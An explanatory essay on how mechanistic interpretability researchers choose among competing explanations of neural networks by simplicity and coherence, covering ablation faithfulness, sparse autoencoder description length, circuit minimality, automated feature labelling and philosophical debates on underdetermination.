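# Choosing among interpretability explanations by simplicity and coherence, and whether those criteria can be validated

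## Explanations of neural networks and the problem of choosing among them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a part of AI research, study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often have more than one account of the same behaviour, each matching the network's outputs about equally well. They choose among these accounts partly by simplicity (the account has few parts, or takes few bits to write down) and partly by coherence (its parts fit together, and fit with what else is known). Scientists in other fields do the same, and philosophers have long argued over whether simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true. The question matters in practice for interpretability because many researchers hope to use these explanations to judge whether an AI system is safe.

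### What is inside a network

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The multipliers, called weights, are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. A neuron is a unit that holds one activation. The networks behind chatbots, called transformers, also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

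An explanation of a network's behaviour identifies which parts of the network produce the behaviour and what those parts compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "where" and the "what". The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, many language models predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how this works in a small two-layer model. One attention head marks each position with the item just before it, so the position of C carries the mark "B". At the second B, a head in the next layer picks out the position marked "B", which holds C, and raises the model's score for C.

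Researchers usually state the "what" in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Single neurons tend to make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern spread over many neurons. Researchers find these directions with a separate tool, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

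An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. Take *h*, the list of activations at one place in the network. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is one latent. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for every latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's value and adds up the results to get *ĥ*, its approximation of *h*. The squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* is the reconstruction error, and the average number of non-zero latents per input is the L0. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

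‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the second term adds up the sizes of the latents. It stands in for L0, which changes in jumps and so gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The number λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in exchange for fewer active latents. A preference for simplicity is therefore at work here before anyone has compared two explanations, and whoever picks λ decides how strong it is. The result is also weaker than it may look. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a trained SAE supplies one sparse way of describing the activations, which does not establish that its latents correspond to a unique set of concepts.

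### Faithfulness, and why it leaves a choice

Researchers test a circuit by ablation: they replace a component's signal with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and observe how the output changes. Ablating everything outside a circuit shows how well the circuit works alone. Its faithfulness is how closely its output then matches the full network's. Researchers score faithfulness in several ways. Barez and colleagues divide the circuit's performance by the network's and call the result sufficiency. Méloux and colleagues count the inputs on which the circuit and the network give different answers.

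An invented case shows what such a score can and cannot settle. A tiny network sorts sentences into questions and statements, using four units:

- The mark unit has the value 2 if the sentence ends in a question mark, and 0 otherwise.
- The word unit is active if the sentence opens with a question word such as "where".
- The order unit is active if a verb comes before its subject.
- The joining unit has the value 2 if the word unit and the order unit are both active, and 0 otherwise.

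The output adds the mark unit to the joining unit, and the network answers "question" if the sum is above 2. The test set has 1,000 sentences, half of them questions with all three clues and half statements with none. The sum is 4 for every question and 0 for every statement, so the network makes no mistakes.

One candidate circuit contains only the mark unit, and a larger one contains the word, order and joining units. To score the small circuit, a researcher leaves the mark unit as it is and holds the joining unit at its average, which is 1. The sum is then 3 for questions and 1 for statements, so every answer agrees with the full network's. The large circuit gives the same sums when the mark unit is held at its average of 1. Both circuits therefore have a faithfulness of 100%, even though the first explanation is that the network relies on punctuation and the second is that it relies on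 grammar.

Changing the type of ablation doesn't help:

| Value put in place of the ablated signals | Small circuit (1 unit) | Large circuit (3 units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the test set | 100% | 100% |
| Value from another sentence, picked at random | about 75% | about 75% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |

With zeros, a question's total is only 2, which does not exceed the threshold of 2, so each circuit classifies every sentence as a statement and agrees with the network half the time. Changing the method therefore changes both circuits' scores a great deal, but in the same way. Results for real networks also depend on the method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of pretrained language models, found that zero ablation and borrowed values gave completely different results for the same neurons.

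Parsimony favors the mark unit, since one part is fewer than three. But the name "Ockham's razor" covers two principles, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains. The milder principle is to remove parts that explain nothing. Hardly anyone objects to that, because the evidence doesn't support such parts. This principle gives no reason to reject the large circuit, where every unit does something, since the joining unit would never switch on without the word unit. Choosing the mark unit requires a stronger principle, that a theory with fewer parts is better even when every part of its rival contributes to the explanation, and the argument for removing idle parts doesn't support that principle.

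In this example, more data would show whether either explanation is right. Every question in the test set had all the clues, so no score computed on that set could distinguish the two explanations. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can test whether sentiment and topic vary independently without cases in which one changes and the other does not. "You live here?" has the question mark but neither of the grammatical clues. The sum is 2 and the network answers "statement", while the small circuit, with the joining unit still held at 1, answers "question". The large circuit makes the same mistake on "Where do you live" without the question mark. Both explanations are wrong, since the network requires the punctuation and the grammar together.

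With a real network, nobody knows beforehand which inputs will distinguish the candidate explanations, or whether the list of candidates is complete. Competing explanations are also common. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in networks of a few neurons, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem appears to persist in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

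### Underdetermination and Kuhn's five criteria

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, when the available evidence is not enough to determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* includes a textbook example. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or another combination that adds up to $10.

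The two circuits are an example of what the encyclopedia calls contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports several theories equally well. The usual comparison is to curve-fitting. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many.

Underdetermination also has a holist form, which concerns failed tests. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a wrong prediction does not show which of them to give up. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They also proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Similarly, the 50% in the table may count against the circuit or against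 the assumption that zero is a fair substitute for a missing signal.

Something other than fit has to do the rest of the work, and the standard list of candidates comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A good theory, according to Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, has five characteristics:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
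- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach well past the observations it was first meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

Simplicity in this sense is more than a count of parts. It overlaps with coherence, to which consistency and scope also belong.

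Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can still disagree about which theory to choose, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no simpler than Ptolemy's if simplicity means less work to compute where a planet will be on a given night. It was simpler as an explanation of the rough pattern of planetary motion, for which Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day explained falling stones and water pumps by a stationary earth at the centre. Even accuracy could support rival theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory accounted for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Two chemists could accept all five criteria, weigh them differently and choose different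 theories without either breaking a rule.

The same can happen with the two circuits. One researcher counts units and picks the mark unit. Another knows of similar networks that turned out to rely on grammar, gives consistency with that work more weight, and picks the large circuit. Largely for this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) brought Kuhn's list into interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. They cite a dispute in which two teams gave incompatible accounts of the same network trained on group operations (a generalised kind of arithmetic). They compare accuracy to a model's score on its training data, and fruitfulness to its score on data held back for testing. They also make the stronger claim that such properties reliably indicate truth.

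### Testing an explanation and testing the rule that chose it

Validating a criterion means showing that explanations which do well on it are right more often, or predict better, than the rivals it rejects. "You live here?" refuted the explanation that parsimony had picked, but it is very weak evidence about parsimony as a rule, because good and bad rules alike can be right in some cases and wrong in others. Measuring how often a rule succeeds requires many cases in which the right answer can be known.

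A test of a criterion is self-supporting if its verdict relies on that same criterion. Suppose a researcher takes 100 networks and finds that the smallest faithful circuit matches the published circuit in 90 of them. If the earlier researchers chose their circuits partly for being small, the matches mainly show that two groups followed the same rule. An independent test reaches its verdict without using the criterion. A researcher might build a known mechanism into a network and check whether the criterion finds it, or compare a circuit's predictions on new inputs with the network's actual output, regardless of the circuit's size. A test can also be partly independent. If someone builds only small mechanisms into the test networks, parsimony will do well for reasons unrelated to ordinary training.

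The worry has a longer history in philosophy. Larry Laudan argued that people exaggerate underdetermination, because evidence and ordinary principles of good reasoning together rule out most of the rivals that logic alone would allow. W. V. O. Quine held that those principles are themselves beliefs open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Laudan on his behalf that changing the principles is likely to look rational by the new ones, just as keeping the old principles looks rational by the old ones. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, asks whether scientists can rule out a rival without circular reasoning that favours what they already believed.

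Interpretability has an advantage over most sciences because a researcher with full access to a neural network can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the network again. The philosophical debate, as Tulodziecki describes it, mostly concerns things that nobody can observe directly. In interpretability, the uncertainty is about which higher-level description of the weights and activations is right. A complete list of the weights reproduces the behaviour perfectly but gives a human reader almost no understanding of it. By the formal definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every circuit counts as a faithful interpretation of itself, and changing the level of abstraction produces more interpretations. Many of these don't compete, since a coarse description and a fine one can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues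 count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour with the same strategy for simplifying it, and still disagree about the algorithm or about where the network implements it.

There are four main views on what would justify using simplicity and coherence to choose between incompatible explanations. The first is that simple and coherent explanations are more likely to be true, in neural networks as in the rest of science. The second is that researchers should trust simplicity only where facts about networks and their training give a reason to expect simple mechanisms. The third is that nobody can test the criteria independently, so researchers can only check them against one another. The fourth is that the criteria have no special connection to truth and are justified because they help people predict what a network will do and use it.

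## How parsimony is measured

All four views assume that people can tell which of two explanations is simpler. Researchers measure simplicity in several ways, which can give different answers because they count different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, the number of things a theory postulates, from elegance, the number and length of its basic principles, and notes that there is usually a trade-off between them. Postulating Neptune, for example, added a planet but let astronomers keep their laws of motion short. Interpretability researchers tend to use "parsimony" for both. Those who study circuits mostly count parts, while those who study features and weights increasingly count bits.

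### Counting the parts of a circuit

Researchers usually measure a circuit's parsimony by its size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, calls the number of edges (connections) a circuit keeps its "minimality". Smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, so the paper compares circuits at equal faithfulness.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used edge counts as their main measure of interpretability. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 small tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that performed the task to a set standard. They averaged the edge counts across tasks using the geometric mean, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. By this measure, the circuits were about 16 times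 smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit that closes a string with the right type of quotation mark, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

These numbers depend on what counts as a node. Gao and colleagues count each neuron and each place where a neuron reads or writes a value, so the simplest circuit with one neuron has three nodes and two edges. Other researchers count a whole attention head as one node, although it contains thousands of weights. Gao and colleagues made one circuit smaller by merging some apparently redundant nodes into a single rescaled node, but they warn that such merging can hide superposition, in which the same units carry several features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of parsimony slippery because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because very complex and very simple entities count equally.

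Parsimony can also be measured by counting kinds of parts. Philosophers usually read Ockham's razor as a rule about kinds, so a second planet counts against a theory less than a second type of matter does. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 26 attention heads, which its discoverers sorted into seven kinds. Whether that circuit is large or fairly small depends on whether the reader counts heads or kinds. Gao and colleagues themselves say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, checking by hand that they could understand what the nodes did.

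### What makes a circuit minimal

A circuit can be free of useless parts without being the smallest one available. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six units:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 if the inputs differ, and 0 otherwise.
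- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the network always outputs x₂. A faithful circuit must also output x₂ for every input.

| Type of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
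| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The circuits in the last two examples share no units. One copies x₂, while the other computes it from x₁ and whether the inputs differ. Neither has an idle part, so only the stronger version of Ockham's razor favors v₁.

Common search methods do not guarantee the strongest type of minimality either. A standard greedy search passes through the network once, deleting each part it can remove without losing faithfulness. If the search repeats this until no single deletion works, it ends with a locally minimal circuit, which may still contain groups of parts that could be removed together. The "smallest circuit" in a paper is therefore often just the smallest one the search found.

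Redundancy causes a different problem. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model favours "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the full model favours the correct name over the repeated one by a margin of 3.56. When the researchers ablated everything outside a 26-head circuit, the average margin was 0.46 lower.

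Wang and colleagues noticed that a faithful circuit could still be missing something. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, and a count of parts prefers it to the two together. But the network uses both, so an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half the mechanism. They therefore added a test of completeness. For every set of parts K within the circuit, this quantity should be small:

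|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

The symbol ∖ means "without", so the test removes the same parts, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether the two still behave alike. C₁ fails this test because when K is the whole of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, while the full model still uses C₂.

A complete circuit could simply include everything, so they also added a test of minimality. For every part v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which this quantity is large:

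|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

Removing v must make a difference once some other parts have been removed. The two circuits together pass this test. Removing one part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact, because C₂ can produce the behaviour alone, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is removed. By the definitions of Hadad and colleagues, the same pair isn't even quasi-minimal, since no single removal breaks the behaviour. Researchers can therefore call the pair minimal or redundant depending on which test they use.

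C₁ on its own also passes the minimality test, so the test does not favour smaller circuits. It only checks whether each part does something. The pair does better on completeness but has more parts than C₁, so a researcher who wants a circuit that is both complete and small must decide how much redundancy to describe.

This conflict between size and completeness arose in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their circuit includes eight of these backup heads. A smaller circuit without them was at least as close to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, so anyone choosing the smaller of two equally faithful circuits would have picked it. Removing parts at random easily showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed that test, but a targeted search found sets of parts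 for which its incompleteness was as high as 87% of the original margin. Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, although some changed the margin by only about 1%.

### From active latents to bits

For features, the simplest count is L0, the number of latents active on a given input. It ignores how many latents there are to choose from, so a researcher can lower it by making the dictionary bigger. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one latent for each activation vector in the data. L0 is then 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the SAE has only memorised the data.

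Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length as a replacement. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each input, the sender must say which latents are active and give their values. It takes log₂ *D* bits to pick out one of *D* latents. If each value takes *B* bits, the total is at most about

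L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

Consider two invented SAEs with the same reconstruction error and 8 bits per value:

| | L0 | Latents in the dictionary | Bits per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE A | 20 | 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 × (8 + 20) = 560 |
| SAE B | 25 | 2¹² (4,096) | 25 × (8 + 12) = 500 |

L0 prefers A and description length prefers B. B uses more latents, but each one takes fewer bits to name.

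The precision of the values also matters, because A would have the shorter description with more than 20 bits per value. Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the choice of precision by rounding the values more and more coarsely until further rounding would push the reconstruction error above a set tolerance.

The formula leaves out the decoder, which the sender needs to send only once. If each latent's direction is stored as 768 numbers at 8 bits each, A's decoder takes about 6.4 billion bits and B's about 25 million. A's decoder adds about 6 bits per input when spread over a billion inputs, but 644 when spread over ten million, which is more than the message itself.

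Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-2. At 7 bits per value, an SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), while sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376. They also give a figure of 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. That figure comes from multiplying *B* by log₂ *D*, but their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin. It is also the only one that loses information, since the SAE captures 93% of the variation in the activations.

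Their main experiment trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with the lowest L0 had large dictionaries, and their features looked like whole digits from the data. Those with a high L0 had features that looked like small fragments or points. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The researchers found the strokes more meaningful, which is a reason to think description length matches human judgement better than L0 does. Nobody knew the right features for this data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the strokes were correct.

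Description length also gives a different result from L0 on feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features X and Y are each present in 10% of inputs, independently. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: X alone, Y alone, and both. The three latents always have a lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20, because an input with both features activates one latent instead of two. But if the sender encodes each latent separately, using the shortest code for how often it is active, the three latents take about 0.954 bits per input and the two take 0.938. If X and Y nearly always occurred together, the three would take fewer bits. Description length therefore favours a separate latent for a combination only when the combination is common enough.

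When one feature implies another, as "bird" implies "animal", a sender can save bits by reporting whether "bird" is active only for inputs where "animal" is active. L0, which counts active latents, penalises this arrangement because every bird activates two latents.

A short code can still be impossible to understand, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require what they call independent additivity, meaning that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results. They use description length to rank only the explanations that meet this requirement.

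More recent work has extended the method to features that need several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions that group directions into blocks and switch each block on or off as a whole. L0 is awkward here, since 8 active blocks of 4 directions could count as 8 or as 32. Reconstruction error cannot rank the methods either, because it improves with every increase in the number of blocks, their size or how many are active. So they added up the bits for four things:

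- which blocks are active
- the values inside those blocks
- the error that remains
- the dictionary, spread over all the inputs

Most of the difference comes from the first item. Choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while choosing 32 separate directions from the same 16,384 takes about 330. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every dictionary size and level of sparsity that Fel and colleagues tried. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Fel and colleagues allowed a 20% error because they found that the model's activations could lose that much information with almost no effect on classifying images or dividing them into regions. Estimating depth required a stricter limit of 10%, and blocks gave shorter descriptions at that limit too. Like any description length, these totals depend on the chosen code,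 and this one uses few bits to name a whole block.

### Simplicity in the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies parsimony to a network's weights instead of its activations. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output.

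A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each position in a text. Its estimate, *g*, is 1 if the model needs the subcomponent there and 0 if the researchers could ablate it without changing the output. Training then partly or fully ablates the unneeded subcomponents and penalises any change in the output. It ablates them both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

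Two other penalties concern parsimony. The first, importance minimality, sums *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents and averages the total over positions. The power *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. This penalty plays the same role as L0.

This penalty has a blind spot. If one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs at different times, splitting it in two does not reduce the number in use at any position. The second penalty, frequency minimality, therefore charges more for subcomponents that the model needs often. It multiplies each *g*ᵖ by

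log₂(1 + *n*)

where *n* is the sum of *g*ᵖ for that subcomponent over the whole batch of text, or roughly the number of positions that need it. Take a batch of 1,000 positions. A subcomponent needed at 500 of them costs 500 × log₂ 501 ÷ 1,000, or about 4.48. Two subcomponents needed at 250 positions each cost about 3.99 together, so the penalty favours the split. Importance minimality is the same in both cases.

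Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also connect it to description length. A small error in a subcomponent does more damage if the model uses that subcomponent often, so its values have to be described more precisely, which takes more bits.

Applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. The comparison with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, used three measures of sparsity: active units per module, active units per layer rebuilt, and total active parameters. When each method had its usual training, the subcomponent method lost less performance at a given sparsity on all three measures. With matched training objectives, it no longer did better on all three.

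They also describe how parsimony could be badly misleading without the ablation tests. Someone could invent a separate component for every input, each producing the right output for that input alone. The model would need exactly one component at a time and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would not explain how the model works. Requiring the output to stay close to the original under every combination of ablations rules this out, because the other components would interfere. The protection was limited in the experiment. The output stayed fairly close to the original after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations but was completely different after 320 steps.

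Bushnaq and colleagues also ask what should have a short description. Their own method gives short descriptions of the weights used on an input, while SAEs give short descriptions of activations. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs. Because a small set of weights can still interact in complicated ways, they call the length of the weights' description "merely a proxy measure". They say nobody has a general, principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

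### The length of a whole explanation

Features and circuits are only parts of an explanation, which also has to tell someone what the parts do. Description length can cover all of it with a two-part code:

L(explanation) + L(behaviour given the explanation)

Parsimony can be measured as the number of bits needed to state an explanation plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. A good explanation keeps this total low. "It predicts the next word" is a very short explanation of a language model, but the corrections would be enormous. A full list of the weights needs no corrections but is extremely long.

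*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses this code but does not add its terms together. In ordinary statistics, adding them makes sense because the data contain noise that a model should not try to fit. A trained network has no such noise, since researchers know its weights exactly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it. The researcher still has to choose that level, and a lower one allows a shorter explanation.

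The length of an explanation also depends on the person receiving it. An engineer may already know a concept that someone else would need a page to learn. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split complexity into two parts. Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts that a person understands. They prove that the shortest version of the explanation is no longer than the sum of the two.

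One example of L_rep uses a small network that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input values. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or connection takes 16. Describing the network as one large table of weights takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as an animal part and a colour part that share some computation takes 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary link between the two parts reduces this to 1,744.

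Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than whether the total rises or falls. This holds for the last step, which removes a connection and some weights and so saves bits whatever the exact values. The first step does depend on those values, because the single table would be shorter than either split version if each component or connection took more than about 75 bits.

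Their parsimony criterion states when such a change improves the explanation. If M is the original description of the network and M′ is a shorter one, the change is an improvement or at least no worse when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The number of bits saved by describing the network more compactly (the left side) must be at least as large as the number of extra bits needed to explain the new parts to a person (the right side). Removing the link in the example saves 80 bits, so it would be a mistake if the new parts took 100 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues judge that separating animal from colour does not make the parts harder to understand, in which case the right side is zero or less and the change is an improvement.

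They do not measure L_int in this example. Their guarantee that a shorter description is also a better explanation assumes that the code gives shorter descriptions to networks people find easier to interpret. They note that researchers have mostly worked on reducing L_rep, because changing a network's description is easier than measuring what a person will understand. Edge counts, L0 and weight penalties all belong on the left side of the inequality, so a good score on any of them does not show whether the criterion is met.

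## How coherence is measured

Researchers use the word "coherence" for at least three properties, and they measure each in a different way:

- The inputs that activate a feature share one description.
- The parts of an explanation fit one another and the data taken together.
- The explanation fits background knowledge and other findings.

Philosophers have mostly discussed the last two. In *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, Zukerman (2024) distinguishes three virtues: an explanation's parts don't contradict each other, no part is tacked on to fix an isolated problem, and the explanation fits other well-supported beliefs. Checking whether a feature's inputs have anything in common is more specific to interpretability, and researchers have largely automated it.

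### Coherence within a feature

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have language models write and check the descriptions, called labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this method for single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it for SAEs. It has four steps:

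1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model some passages that activate the latent, with the active words marked, and ask for a short label. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
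4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The closeness of the match is the score.

For example, one latent was active on "return", "circle back" and "retreat", and its label described words for movement or change that often indicate a return. A model with this label should pick out a new passage containing "go back" and reject one about frozen pizzas. The scoring step has several versions:

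| Score | What the scoring model does | What the number measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent is on every token | The correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the latent | How well it separates active from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a passage match the label | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks |
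| Intervention | Reads text that the network wrote while researchers changed the latent | How much more likely the label becomes than after reading ordinary output |

A low score may reflect an incoherent feature, a poor label, or a scoring model too weak to apply the label. This is another case of holist underdetermination.

A high score can also be misleading. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels on new sentences. On average, the neuron was active on only 64% of the inputs its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron.

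Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five picked at random. The mistake affects the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 10,000, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.05%. Labels that are too broad can therefore score very well.

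The way researchers build the test can also make a score hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Passages that didn't activate the latent averaged 3.6 marked words, and passages that did averaged 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the label. Given the number of marks on the inactive passages, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two types of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

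The labels still contain real information, and the scoring models may not have used the shortcut. When Chen removed the clue, the one stored scorer that was retested did about as well as before. On ordinary stretches of text, another model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right labels and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. But a score of 84% means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score. Chen also mentions the related problem that SAEs trained on random networks can score close to normal ones.

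Scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model writing the labels or the wording of the labels. For simulation scores on one small language model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Much of this instability doesn't show in average scores. On three of the four scores tested, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less, so using these scores to pick the most coherent features is partly picking at random.

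A label that works on the test passages may still cover less than a reader would assume. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features whose labels described a meaning and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as they failed on reworded English. Four is an upper bound, because Karne had picked the features partly for responding to English. That choice doesn't affect a second comparison, in which the features missed Serbian text in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin letters.

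### Coherence among parts and data

An explanation of a computation needs more than good labels. Méloux and colleagues add a requirement they call consistency. An explanation comes with a mapping, which translates the network's activations into the values of the explanation's variables. Researchers can find a variable's value either by running the network and translating the result, or by translating the earlier activations and running the explanation's algorithm on them. The mapping is consistent if both methods always give the same answer.

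In the invented network that sorts questions from statements, the joining unit is 2 if the word and order units are both active and 0 otherwise. An explanation might translate 2 as "grammatical question" and 0 as "not a grammatical question". One version of the algorithm requires both clues (AND), and another requires at least one (OR).

| Word and order units | Run the network, then translate | Translate, then apply AND | Translate, then apply OR |
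| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither active | No | No | No |
| Only one active | No | No | Yes |
| Both active | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AND is consistent and OR is not, because they differ when only one unit is active. But the 1,000 test sentences contain no such case, so a researcher using only those sentences would find both consistent. Like faithfulness, consistency depends on which inputs the researcher tests.

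Testing on more inputs doesn't always narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if the explanation translates both 1 and 2 as "yes", and AND if it translates only 2 as "yes". Both translations are consistent on every possible input. Méloux and colleagues searched one tiny network for such translations and found an average of over 500 consistent interpretations for each perfect circuit.

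Consistency is all or nothing. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, propose a measure with degrees, called co-explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt for interpretability. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, it is

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σ log P(xᵢ | E)

The first term is the log of the probability of all the observations together, given E. The second is the sum of the logs of the probabilities of each observation alone, given E. The difference measures how much better E predicts the observations together than it would if they were unrelated.

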